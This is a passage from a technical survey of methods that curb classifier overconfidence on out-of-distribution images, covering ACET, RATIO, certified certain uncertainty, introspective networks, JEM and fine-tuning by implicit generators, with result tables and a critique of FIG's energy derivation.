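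ACET maximises its confidence penalty over the input, so it finds points where the classifier is wrongly certain. Lee and colleagues' generator instead minimises the penalty, together with the classifier, so it moves away from such points. Their method relies on low confidence spreading outwards from the edge of the data. They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When they drew 100 outliers from a square with sides of 100, the classifier stayed overconfident near the data. When they drew 100 from a square with sides of 40, confidence was low everywhere in the larger square except near the data. A hundred points can surround a cluster in two dimensions, but surrounding one is much harder in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour photograph.

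On images, the joint loss improved detection considerably over ordinary training. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on LSUN scenes, FPR95 fell from 86.0% to 60.9% and AUROC rose from 40.7% to 75.1%. For an SVHN classifier on the same scenes, FPR95 fell from 53.7% to 1.1%. The CIFAR-10 baseline was unusually weak, since an AUROC of 40.7% is worse than guessing. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, a more accurate classifier, reached an AUROC of 87.2% on LSUN classrooms. Lee and colleagues also used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose the penalty weight, batch size and learning rate, so their method had some access to the outliers it had to detect.

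In a side experiment, they tested an extra class for outliers, which Nguyen and colleagues had used for fooling images. They trained one CIFAR-10 classifier to put SVHN images in an eleventh class and another to give them near-uniform probabilities. Both networks detected SVHN almost perfectly. On LSUN scenes, AUROC was 5.6% with the extra class and 34.8% with uniform probabilities, both below the 40.7% of ordinary training. An extra class seems to overfit more to the training outliers, but neither approach generalised from a single narrow set.

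### RATIO

ACET and adversarial training run the same kind of search in different places, one around outliers and the other around real examples. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combined them in a method called RATIO:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_i}L(y,p(z))\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o}L(\mathcal U,p(z))\Big].$$

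The first term is adversarial training within a distance $\epsilon_i$ of each real image. The second trains the network to output equal class probabilities throughout a ball of radius $\epsilon_o$ around each outlier. The loss $L$ is the cross-entropy between the target distribution and the network's output. When the target is uniform, $L$ differs only by a constant from the divergence that Lee and colleagues used, so the second term is their confidence penalty with ACET's search added.

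The new penalty slightly changes which points the search selects. With three classes, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0.000001) give a higher loss against a uniform target than (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), because a class probability close to zero adds a large amount to the loss. The search can therefore select a point where the network confidently excludes one class over a point where it confidently chooses one. Equal probabilities minimise both this loss and the original, which Augustin and colleagues replaced because they found it harder to optimise.

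For CIFAR-10, RATIO used $\epsilon_o=1$ and an $\epsilon_i$ of 0.25 or 0.5, measured in Euclidean distance. A distance of 1, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each value by fewer than 5 of 255 brightness levels, so these searches cover a much smaller region than the original ACET search. RATIO also replaced the noise outliers with photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection treated as a stand-in for natural images in general.

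The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Robust accuracy is the accuracy after a strong attack has moved each test image by up to 0.5. The AUROC figures are means over six OOD sets, four of photographs and two of noise. For the worst case, a search first moves each OOD input by up to 1 to raise the network's confidence. Outlier exposure trains on the same outlier photographs without a search.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC | Worst-case AUROC |
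|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| AT, $\epsilon_i=0.25$ | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| AT, $\epsilon_i=0.5$ | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| RATIO, $\epsilon_i=0.25$ | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |
| RATIO, $\epsilon_i=0.5$ | 91.1% | 73.3% | 95.6% | 83.6% |

Adversarial training alone lowered AUROC for ordinary OOD detection from 94.2% to as low as 88.9%. It stabilises the label around real images, but its loss has no term for inputs elsewhere. Outlier exposure gave the best AUROC on unaltered outliers, but a small search around them defeated it almost completely.

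RATIO with the smaller radius matched the robust accuracy of adversarial training with the larger radius, and its accuracy on unperturbed images was 2.7 points higher. ACET reached 52.3% robust accuracy without training on any perturbed CIFAR-10 images, which is surprising because its penalty applies only to outliers. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the outlier term teaches the network to ignore small, meaningless changes in general, and that the additional images reduce overfitting. The comparison with adversarial training is therefore not quite equal, because RATIO used a large set of photographs that adversarial training did not. Augustin and colleagues also used robust accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training, which may have raised the absolute figures a little.

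The ACET row comes from a smaller network than the others because ACET did not train reliably on the larger one. The search in step 2 has to find nearly the most confident point, and 20 iterations were often too few. Even with up to 40, training on the larger network repeatedly ended with a confidence near 10% on real CIFAR-10 images as well. On CIFAR-100, ACET failed with both network sizes. RATIO has the same outlier term but trained without trouble, so its adversarial training on real images seems to stabilise it.

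The results on CIFAR-100 were weaker. RATIO with the smaller radius had an accuracy of 74.4%, against 81.5% for ordinary training, and a mean worst-case AUROC of 54.5%. Noise raises that mean, which is 40.5% on the four sets of photographs alone. After a small search, the network was therefore usually more confident about these outliers than about real test images.

The outlier term also made RATIO underconfident on ordinary images. Before correction, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 26.1 percentage points, because half of its training images had a uniform target. Augustin and colleagues reduced the gap to 4.6 points by multiplying the logits by about 2.3.

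When the search ran further from an outlier photograph, up to a distance of 3, the images began to show features of the target class. Adversarially trained networks produced such features too, but often reached high confidence before the features were clear. Around real CIFAR-10 images, class features appeared at a distance of only 1. This limits any method that searches a robust network for samples and trains on them as outliers. If the search goes too far, it produces images that do resemble the target class, and training then penalises the network for being correctly confident about them.

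ACET, the joint loss and RATIO all penalise confidence but do not constrain the energy. Yin and colleagues later kept RATIO's two-part structure but replaced the confidence penalty with a penalty on energy.

### Bounds that hold for every input

A failed search does not prove that a region contains no confident point. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a proof by changing the architecture. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), combines the softmax output $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ with two simple density models, $q_{\text{in}}$ for the training data and $q_{\text{out}}$ for outliers:

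$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)\,q_{\text{in}}(x)+\frac{\lambda}{K}\,q_{\text{out}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,q_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

The output is close to the ordinary softmax where $q_{\text{in}}$ dominates, and close to $1/K$ for every class where $q_{\text{out}}$ dominates. Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution one. Wider Gaussians decay more slowly, so $q_{\text{out}}$ always dominates far from the data. The ReLU network's own confidence still approaches 1 there, as the theorem requires, but it has almost no effect on the output.

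For any input, confidence is at most $\frac1K\big(1+\frac{K-1}{\lambda}\frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)}{q_{\text{out}}(x)}\big)$. With ten classes and $\lambda=1$, it is below 11% wherever $q_{\text{out}}$ is more than 90 times $q_{\text{in}}$. Because the densities are Gaussian mixtures, Meinke and Hein could also bound this ratio over a region around a point.

They used these regions to test other methods. Around each of 200 random noise images, they took the largest region in which CCU's confidence is guaranteed to stay within 1.1 times the minimum. They then searched it for a point where another network's confidence exceeds that network's median confidence on real test images. For CIFAR-10, the search succeeded every time against ordinary training, outlier exposure and the joint loss of Lee and colleagues. It never succeeded there against ACET with Tiny Images as the starting points, but it succeeded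 against ACET in 3.0% of cases on SVHN and 3.5% on CIFAR-100.

ACET did much worse when Meinke and Hein trained it around uniform noise with the original limit of 0.3 per pixel value. The search then succeeded in 64.5% of cases on CIFAR-10 and in more than 95% on SVHN and CIFAR-100. They explain that the test regions are large and have a different shape, so they overlap little with the regions searched in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because ACET trained around photographs did well in the same test regions. The variety of the starting images may matter more than how close they are to the test inputs. Either way, Hein and colleagues' near-perfect result for searches around noise depended partly on testing with the same search region as in training.

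CCU's guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly, with an error rate of 5.8% on CIFAR-10 against 5.6% for ordinary training. The test favours CCU, however, because CCU's own guarantee defines the regions tested, and all of them surround random noise rather than photographs of unfamiliar objects. The density models also misclassify some real images as out-of-distribution. CCU gave 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs a confidence below 11%, as low as the limit it guarantees for noise.

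## Training a classifier as a density model: introspective networks and JEM, 2017-2020

CCU relies on density models separate from the classifier. Between 2017 and 2020, other researchers instead fitted the density implied by a classifier's own logits, by drawing samples from the classifier and training against them. They raised the energy of the samples and lowered the energy of real images, so that the samples would come to resemble real images. ACET and RATIO, by contrast, treat every sample as an outlier.

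### Introspective networks

Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, trained a classifier on images that it had generated itself. They called these images pseudo-negatives, because each one serves as a negative example of the class it imitates. Their introspective convolutional network (ICN) repeats three steps:

1. Start from Gaussian noise and follow the gradient of class $k$'s logit upwards until the network assigns the image to class $k$.
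2. Add the image to a growing set of pseudo-negatives for that class.
3. Retrain the network on the real images and on all the pseudo-negatives so far.

The idea comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a classifier separates real images of one class (+) from negatives (−), and the two are equally common. If its probabilities are exactly right, they satisfy

$$p(x\mid +)=\frac{p(+\mid x)}{p(-\mid x)}\,p(x\mid -).$$

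Multiplying the density of the negatives by the classifier's odds therefore gives the density of the real images. With a single logit $f(x)$, the odds equal $\exp f(x)$, so $-f(x)$ acts as an energy. The algorithm follows this argument only loosely, because it uses Gaussian noise for $p(x\mid -)$, while the network's actual negatives also include other classes and earlier pseudo-negatives. Jin and colleagues prove that the distribution of pseudo-negatives never moves further from the real one, but they assume that the classifier improves in every round.

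For $K$ classes, ICN adds a penalty of $\log(1+\exp f_k(x))$ for each pseudo-negative $x$ of class $k$. The penalty is about 5 when the logit $f_k(x)$ is 5, and less than 0.01 when it is −5. The penalty doesn't depend on the other logits, so, as with an energy penalty, the network can reduce it without becoming less confident.

The table gives test errors for ICN and three alternatives. One alternative replaces the pseudo-negatives with random noise. Another uses label smoothing, a standard remedy for overconfidence that trains the network on slightly softened labels.

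| Data | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Random noise | ICN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.77% | 0.69% | 0.77% | 0.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.38% | 12.65% | 11.94% | 11.46% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 7.06% | 6.89% | 6.90% | 6.70% |
| SVHN | 2.01% | 1.96% | 1.99% | 1.95% |

ICN's improvements are small. Its gain of 0.05 percentage points on MNIST is five test digits out of 10,000, and label smoothing did better. On CIFAR-10, random noise alone gave nearly half of ICN's improvement. Adding Langevin noise to the search or continuing it to a higher confidence changed the MNIST error by at most 0.03 percentage points.

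Jin and colleagues also claimed better resistance to adversarial examples. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the kind that PGD repeats. When they attacked the ordinary network, 5,111 of the altered digits fooled it, and 3,134 of those also fooled ICN. That comparison favours ICN, because the attack targeted the other network. When they attacked ICN directly, 2,679 digits fooled it, about half the ordinary network's 5,111.

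ICN was primarily a classifier, and its samples served to train it. *Introspective Generative Modeling* (2017) applies the same loop to unlabelled images, training a sequence of classifiers to separate the training data from pseudo-negatives. Lee, Xu and colleagues report in *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017) that such sequences typically needed 10 to 60 networks to produce good images. Their method, WINN, needs only one. It minimises the average logit on pseudo-negatives minus the average logit on real images, plus a term that keeps the slope of the logit close to 1.

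WINN lowered the error of a small MNIST network from 0.89% to 0.67%, but slightly raised that of a stronger one, from 0.45% to 0.48%. It helped more against one-step attacks. The share of adversarial digits that fooled the small network fell from 32.4% to 8.0%, compared with 19.0% for ICN. On SVHN it fell from 29.3% to 19.5%, but this was a very mild test, with perturbations of less than one brightness level out of 255, when the usual limit is 8. Neither the ICN nor the WINN results include an attack with repeated steps.

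Lee, Xu and colleagues also showed that the samples depend heavily on how the network was trained. They took the discriminator of a GAN trained on celebrity faces and followed its gradient towards images that it classified as real. The resulting images did not look like faces, whereas those from a WINN network with the same architecture did. The GAN's discriminator had learned to reject its generator's mistakes, but it had never trained on images found by following its own gradient.

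### The gradient of the log-density

Grathwohl and colleagues note the similarity to introspective networks, but they start from the likelihood. Their Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) maximises the log-probability of each labelled example, which splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x).$$

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy objective. The second fixes the common level of the logits, which cross-entropy leaves free. Since $\log p(x)=-E(x)-\log Z$, its gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$ requires the gradient of $\log Z$:

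$$\nabla_\theta\log Z=\frac1Z\int\nabla_\theta\, e^{-E(x')}\,dx'=-\int p(x')\,\nabla_\theta E(x')\,dx'.$$

The unknown $Z$ has become an average over the model's own density. Averaging over the training data as well gives

$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(x)\big]=\mathbb E_{x'\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x')\big]-\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x)\big].$$

Following this gradient raises the energy of samples from the model and lowers the energy of real data. If the two distributions are the same, the averages are equal and the gradient is zero.

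A toy example with three possible inputs shows how the two terms balance. Suppose each input has its own adjustable energy, and the data contain the inputs in proportions 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the energies start equal, the model gives each input a probability of one third. The gradient for each energy is the model's probability minus the data's, so the first energy falls at a rate of 0.47, while the second rises at 0.13 and the third at 0.33. The second energy rises even though its input appears in the data, because the model produces that input too often. As the model produces the third input less often, that input's energy rises more slowly.

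JEM differs from a confidence penalty mainly in how it treats realistic samples. When a JEM sample looks like a real photograph of a frog, the upward push on the sample's energy offsets the downward push on the energy of real frogs. A confidence penalty would instead punish the classifier for a correct answer, as can happen in RATIO when the search goes too far. The implicit generator in *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* carries the same risk because it favours low-entropy inputs. JEM doesn't need its samples to be OOD, but it also doesn't directly train the classifier to have a particular level of confidence on those that are.

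### How JEM trains

Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of real images and compute the cross-entropy loss.
2. Pick starting images from a replay buffer, a store of 10,000 samples from earlier steps. With a probability of 5%, replace a starting image with uniform noise.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run 20 Langevin steps, with very weak noise, on each starting image.
4. Add the energy of the real images minus the energy of the samples to the cross-entropy, update the weights, and return the samples to the buffer.

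The original pseudocode reverses the sign of the energy difference in step 4, which would train the density in the wrong direction. A later version in Knopov's *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) has the correct sign.

The buffer makes training practical. One Langevin step takes about as much computation as one training step of an ordinary classifier, and chains that started from noise each time needed at least 80 steps. With the buffer, a chain continues from where it stopped, and with a 5% chance of a restart it lasts an average of 20 visits, or 400 Langevin steps. However, the weights change between visits. In Knopov's reproduction, with batches of 64, about 156 weight updates separate visits to a stored image.

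Splitting the likelihood into $\log p(y\mid x)$ and $\log p(x)$ protects the classifier from sampling errors, because the network can compute the cross-entropy exactly and only the density term depends on the sampling chains. Grathwohl and colleagues also tried the split that earlier energy-based models had used, $\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)$, in which classification depends on the samples too. With that split, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%.

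### Accuracy and samples

JEM's 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compares with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of the difference comes from removing batch normalisation, a layer that makes the output for one image depend on the rest of its batch. Without that layer, ordinary training reached 93.6%, so the density term itself lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. On SVHN, JEM matched ordinary training at about 96.7%. On CIFAR-100, it reached 72.2%, 2 points below ordinary training. However, its confidence there matched its accuracy almost perfectly, whereas the ordinary network was badly overconfident on test images.

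Two scores, both computed with a pretrained network, measure the quality of JEM's samples. The Inception score rises when images are recognisable and varied. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the network's internal features on generated and real images, and lower is better. JEM's Inception score of 8.76 was close to those of dedicated generators, such as 8.59 for a GAN, but its FID of 38.4 was worse than the GAN's 25.5. The comparison favours JEM because its scores cover only the 10% of samples with the highest confidence. Without this selection, its Inception score was about 7.8.

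The 100 samples to which the model assigned the highest density were all cars, and within each class the most probable samples had a centred object on a white background. Content also depended on the age of the chain, which would not happen if the chains had converged. Young chains almost always showed frogs, and old ones almost always showed cars. Grathwohl and colleagues regarded this as a degeneracy of the replay buffer.

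### Energy and confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The table shows AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column uses a score from the JEM paper, the size of the gradient of $\log p(x)$ with respect to the image. A point can have high density and still be practically impossible to sample if the density drops steeply around it. The score therefore treats inputs with a large gradient as out-of-distribution.

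| Test inputs | Ordinary network, confidence | JEM, confidence | JEM, energy | JEM, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 93% | 89% | 67% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 85% | 87% | 67% | 82% |
| Celebrity faces | 62% | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | 77% | 75% | 65% | 78% |
| Uniform noise | 97% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Constant image | 99% | 84% | 51% | 75% |

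JEM's energy was much better than the density from Glow, a generative model that computes $p(x)$ exactly. Glow's AUROC on SVHN was 5%, so it nearly always assigned higher density to house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on. But JEM's energy was worse than an ordinary classifier's confidence on four of the six sets, and much worse on SVHN.

The difference between JEM's energy and its confidence matters in practice. Its energy separated uniform noise from photographs perfectly, but its confidence was usually higher on noise than on a real test image. A classifier trained the ordinary way didn't have this problem.

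In another test, Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and searched for images that each network would label "car" with more than 90% confidence. The search found unstructured noise for the ordinary network, images with some structure for an adversarially trained network, and images with recognisable features of cars for JEM. They concluded that JEM does not confidently classify nonsensical images. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 41% in the table, unless JEM confidently assigns the noise to some class other than "car", which this search would not reveal.

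### Robustness to small perturbations

Grathwohl and colleagues expected JEM to resist adversarial examples because its training resembles adversarial training. They attacked 300 CIFAR-10 test images using PGD with 40 steps and 20 random restarts. JEM withstood considerably larger perturbations than an ordinarily trained classifier, although it had never trained on adversarial examples. But at many perturbation sizes it was less robust than adversarially trained classifiers.

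They could increase robustness further by running up to ten Langevin steps on each test image before classifying it, to move the image back towards a more probable one. Such defences can look strong because they hide useful gradients from the attacker. The researchers therefore let PGD use gradients through the Langevin steps, averaged over several runs, and also tried attacks that need no gradients. PGD remained the stronger attack, which suggests the robustness did not come only from hidden gradients. An adversarially trained network often loses much of its robustness when the attacker uses a different measure of perturbation size than the one used in training, but JEM gained some robustness under both measures they tried.

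### What short chains leave out

The derivation requires samples from $p(x)$, but 20 steps from a stored image produce samples from some other distribution $q(x)$, which depends on the starting points, the number of steps and the noise. The update actually follows

$$\mathbb E_{x'\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x')\big]-\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x)\big].$$

The expected update is zero when $q$ matches the data, even if $p$ does not. Training can therefore make the chains end in realistic images while leaving the density wrong. In the three-input example, if the chains never reach the third input, no samples raise its energy and no data lower it, so its energy stays where it started. This limits how much JEM can reduce false certainty, because low-energy regions that the chains never visit get no direct correction.

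JEM's weak noise is a second source of bias, which longer chains would not remove. Nijkamp and colleagues analysed short chains in 2019. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) cites that work among the evidence that truncated chains bias the gradient and make training unstable.

Knopov's results show the difference between $p$ and $q$. Images in the replay buffer of one trained JEM had an FID of 44.5. When he ran 1,000 steps from noise on the same network, the FID was 52.9. Converged chains would have given about the same FID from either start.

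Biased chains can still train a good generator. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained an energy model on its own Langevin samples and reached an FID of 3.82 on ImageNet, better than unguided diffusion models of similar size. Their model is not a classifier, and it works on compressed representations of images instead of pixels. They describe their sampler as "efficient but biased" and add a loss term to bring its output closer to the model's density. A gap remained, since running chains past 60 steps made images sharper but worsened the FID, as the samples bunched around the most probable kinds of image.

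### Why training diverges

JEM's energy term has no lower limit, because the network can always reduce the loss by raising the energy of the samples. Good sampling chains prevent this by moving away from any region whose energy has risen. Grathwohl and colleagues found that training was stable while real images and samples had similar energies. Occasionally the buffer supplied an image with higher energy than random noise. That image's gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others', and the network diverged.

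Clipping the gradients or ignoring the unusual images either failed to stabilise JEM's training or made the results worse. Lowering the learning rate and running more Langevin steps helped, but both slowed training. In most cases, Grathwohl and colleagues restarted from a saved copy of the model with a different random seed, often more than once in the runs that produced their published results.

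Knopov reproduced the method without such interventions. He used 40 Langevin steps from the beginning, the number Grathwohl and colleagues had used as a remedy. His two runs reached accuracies of 92.9% and 92.5%, then collapsed at epochs 116 and 122 of a planned 150. In the runs where he could log the collapse, the average energy of the samples jumped from about −0.3 to about 38, while the average energy of real images rose only to 1 or less, and test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%. This is consistent with a single bad image in the buffer causing the collapse, but he had not kept the records needed to identify it.

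### A different sampler on CIFAR-10

Knopov mainly wanted to know whether a better sampler would help. He tested a predictor-corrector method, which alternates plain gradient steps with noisy Langevin steps. Its theoretical advantage depends on noise that shrinks during sampling. JEM's noise is constant, which makes the length of the original predictor step zero, so he used an ordinary gradient step instead. He trained two networks with this sampler, giving it the same number of gradient evaluations as Langevin sampling.

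Both of the new runs also diverged, at epochs 115 and 132. Their mean AUROC over five OOD datasets was 70.8%, against 70.2% for Langevin sampling, a difference smaller than the gap between the two new runs. When Knopov generated images from noise with one fixed network, the new sampler gave a worse FID, 57.8 against 52.9. Two runs per method are too few to show that the samplers are equally good. Knopov estimates that showing this would take about 12 runs per method and 680 hours on a data-centre GPU. He expects that stopping the divergence will require larger changes, such as replacing Langevin sampling with a PGD search, as Yin and colleagues did.

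The reproduction also casts doubt on JEM's energy as an OOD detector. During training, AUROC on SVHN ranged from 42% to 57% in one Langevin run and from 34% to 61% in the other, and neither reached the original 67%. For long periods, both networks assigned higher probability to house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they had trained on. Running the sampler on test images before scoring them made detection worse for every dataset he tried.

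Liu and colleagues had obtained an AUROC of 91% on SVHN and 85% on textures from the energy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, without any density training. Knopov's four networks reached 57–62% and 73–75%. The comparison is inexact because the architectures differ, but the large gap suggests that fitting the density in this way makes the energy a worse detector than ordinary training does. An ordinary classifier's energy closely follows its top logit, which carries information about the classes. JEM's extra term instead pushes the energy towards a density over pixels, and Glow's results show that even an exactly computed density can be higher for house numbers than for photographs.

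### Tests on tables and human judgements

d'Hondt and colleagues extended JEM to tables of numbers and categories, and compared it with other models that both classify and generate, on 29 datasets. They trained one version with Langevin sampling for the numerical columns and a separate random update for the categorical ones. A second version avoids sampling by comparing the energy of each real row with that of randomly altered copies. This is cheaper and removes the bias from short chains, but the altered copies lie around real rows, so it does not search the rest of the input space for low-energy regions.

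The energy-based models classified competitively but generated less realistic rows than the other joint models. A probabilistic circuit, which computes its density exactly, was the best joint model at small computing budgets, and a pretrained transformer was the best at larger ones. Even these rarely beat a separate classifier and generator with the same computing budget, though they often came close.

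Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used JEM to study how the training objective affects a network's resemblance to human vision. They trained 11 versions with the same architecture and data but different weights on the two parts of the likelihood, from pure classification to pure density modelling. They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, including judgements of gloss, reliance on shape or texture, and the parts of an image that people find informative. On every benchmark, a mixture came closest to people, often one with nearly equal weights.

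That pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine of the 11 versions are mixtures. If the weighting had no effect, a mixture would still win all six benchmarks by chance about 30% of the time. The clustering near equal weights is stronger evidence. The benchmark most relevant to false certainty uses CIFAR-10 images that people find ambiguous, and compares the network's class probabilities with the spread of human answers. A mixture matched the human answers best there too, so some density training may make a classifier's uncertainty more like people's, at least for images from the distribution it was trained on.

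## Fine-tuning by implicit generators (FIG): how the method works

Fine-tuning by implicit generators (FIG), like JEM, generates samples by running noisy gradient steps on an energy computed from the classifier's logits. JEM trains the classifier until these samples resemble real images, whereas FIG treats them as outliers and trains the classifier to be unsure of them, which makes its aim closer to ACET's. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021) proposed the method and coined the term "distributional vulnerability" in *Revealing Distributional Vulnerability of Explicit Discriminators by Implicit Generators*. They later revised the paper under the title *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, which Zhao's *Publications* page lists as a 2023 journal article.

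FIG starts from a classifier that has finished ordinary training and repeats two steps. First, a short search using the current network generates a few images that the network is expected to classify confidently. Then an update fits the weights to a batch of real examples and makes the class probabilities on the generated images more uniform.

### Distributional vulnerability

Zhao and colleagues distinguish distributional vulnerability, which is false confidence on OOD inputs, from distributional uncertainty, which they describe as low confidence on in-distribution inputs. They also conjecture that each classifier has its own vulnerability. Different training data lead to different weights, and different architectures represent inputs differently, so two classifiers should be falsely confident on different inputs. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues partly support this, since two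 copies of AlexNet often gave an image the same label but rarely both did so with near-certain confidence.

If the conjecture is right, outliers chosen in advance, such as Gaussian noise or blends of two training images, will miss many of the inputs that a particular network gets wrong, which is a reason to draw them from the network's own energy function instead.

### From entropy to an energy

A confident prediction has low entropy, so Zhao and colleagues begin with a density that is higher where the entropy $H(x)$ is lower:

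$$q(x)\propto G(x)=c-H(x),\qquad c\ge\log K.$$

Entropy never exceeds $\log K$, so the constant $c$ keeps $G$ from going negative. They consider this density intractable to sample from, because they have no analytic expression for it, and replace $G$ with an upper bound. With $h(x)=\sum_k\exp f_k(x)$, the derivation has four steps:

1. Write the entropy in terms of the logits, which gives $G=\frac{1}{h}\sum_k f_k\exp f_k+\log\frac{\exp c}{h}$.
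2. Use the inequality $\log u\le u/e$, which holds for every positive $u$, to replace the last term. The result is $G\le\frac{1}{h}\big(\sum_k f_k\exp f_k+\exp(c-1)\big)$.
3. Write the right-hand side as $\exp(-A)$, where $A=\log h-\log\big(\sum_k f_k\exp f_k+\exp(c-1)\big)$. Any lower bound on $A$ now gives an upper bound on $G$.
4. Bound the two logarithms separately, using $\log h\ge\sum_k f_k$ for the first and $\log u\le u-1$ for the second. Up to a constant, $A$ is then at least $\sum_k f_k-\sum_k f_k\exp f_k$.

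The last expression becomes the energy:

$$E(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)\big(1-\exp f_k(x)\big),\qquad q(x)\propto\exp(-E(x)).$$

Large logits make the exponential overflow, so the sampler uses a modified energy $\hat E$, in which every logit is first divided by 5.

### Checking the bounds

Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 needs the expression inside the second logarithm to be non-negative, which the condition on $c$ ensures. The minimum of $f\exp f$ is $-1/e$, so the sum over classes is at least $-K/e$, and $\exp(c-1)$ is at least $K/e$.

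The first inequality in step 4 is false in general. For two logits of 3, the left side is $\log(2e^3)=3.69$ and the right side is 6. Zhao and colleagues cite Jensen's inequality, but that inequality involves the mean of the logits, not their sum:

$$\log\sum_{k}\exp f_k\ \ge\ \log K+\frac1K\sum_k f_k.$$

Their version therefore holds whenever the logits sum to at most $\frac{K\log K}{K-1}$, which is 2.56 for ten classes. This includes networks whose logits sum to about zero.

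In the paper, the second inequality in step 4 subtracts $\exp(c-1)-1$ where it should add it. This sign error affects only a constant, which cancels when the density is normalised, and a later line of the derivation restores the correct sign.

The final bound on $G$ holds for all logits despite the false step, but it is uninformative. Each term $f(1-\exp f)$ is zero or negative because its two factors never have the same sign, so the energy is never above zero and $\exp(-E)$ is at least 1. The bound multiplies $\exp(-E)$ by the constant $\exp(\exp(c-1)-1)$, which is always at least $c$, the largest value $G$ can take. With ten classes and $c=\log 10$, $G$ is at most 2.30 and the bound is at least 14.6. A constant energy of zero would satisfy the same bound, so the bound is no reason to expect $\exp(-E)$ to be high where $G$ is high.

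The three-class example from the start of the report shows how the ranking changes. The table uses $c=\log 3$. Higher values in the third and fourth columns mean the input is more probable, but in the last column lower values mean this.

| Logits | Confidence | $G=c-H$ | Bound after step 2 | Energy $\hat E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 1.02 | 4.94 | −1.72 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.333 | 0.00 | 5.00 | −5.15 |
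| (15, 10, 10) | 0.987 | 1.02 | 14.93 | −82.81 |

The original density gives the undecided input (5, 5, 5) zero probability, but the final energy makes it about 31 times as probable as the confident input (5, 0, 0). The order of the two inputs has already reversed after step 2, although that step is valid. Entropy depends only on the differences between logits because the term $-\log h$ cancels their common level. Step 2 replaces that term with one that is close to zero when the logits are large, so the common level then affects the energy. The first and last rows have identical class probabilities, but their energies differ by 81.

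Using Jensen's inequality correctly would not solve this. The energy would become $\sum_k f_k(1/K-\exp f_k)$. After the same division by 5, (5, 0, 0) would have an energy of −2.38 and (5, 5, 5) an energy of −7.15.

The revised paper, *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, contrasts FIG with JEM. It argues that JEM's density does not constrain the logits, so its samples need not be confident, whereas a density based on negative entropy favours confident inputs. The claim about negative entropy is true of $G$, but the energy FIG actually uses has the same weakness as JEM's. In the example, JEM's energy makes the undecided input only about three times as probable as the confident one.

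The bounds were also unnecessary. Langevin sampling needs the gradient of the log-density but not the normalising constant. For the original density, that gradient is $-\nabla_x H(x)/(c-H(x))$, which backpropagation can compute as easily as the gradient of $E$. The replacement density also has an unknown normalising constant, so the bounds did not remove that difficulty.

Exact samples from the original density would have been little use, however, because $G$ varies too little. With $c=\log K$, an input that the classifier is completely certain about is only twice as probable as one whose prediction has half the maximum entropy. Suppose $G$ averages a tenth of its maximum over all possible images. A region of confident predictions that fills one part in $10^{50}$ of the space would then receive at most one sample in $10^{49}$. Finding such regions requires a search that follows the slope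 towards them, as FIG's sampler does in practice.

### Why the search can still find confident images

An ordinarily trained network may never produce logits of (5, 5, 5) because of how its last layer is trained. That layer computes each logit as $f_k(x)=w_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features from the layers below. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_k$ is $\phi(x)$ times the derivative with respect to logit $k$, and those derivatives sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the vectors $w_k$, which starts out small, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. The same holds for the biases $b_k$.

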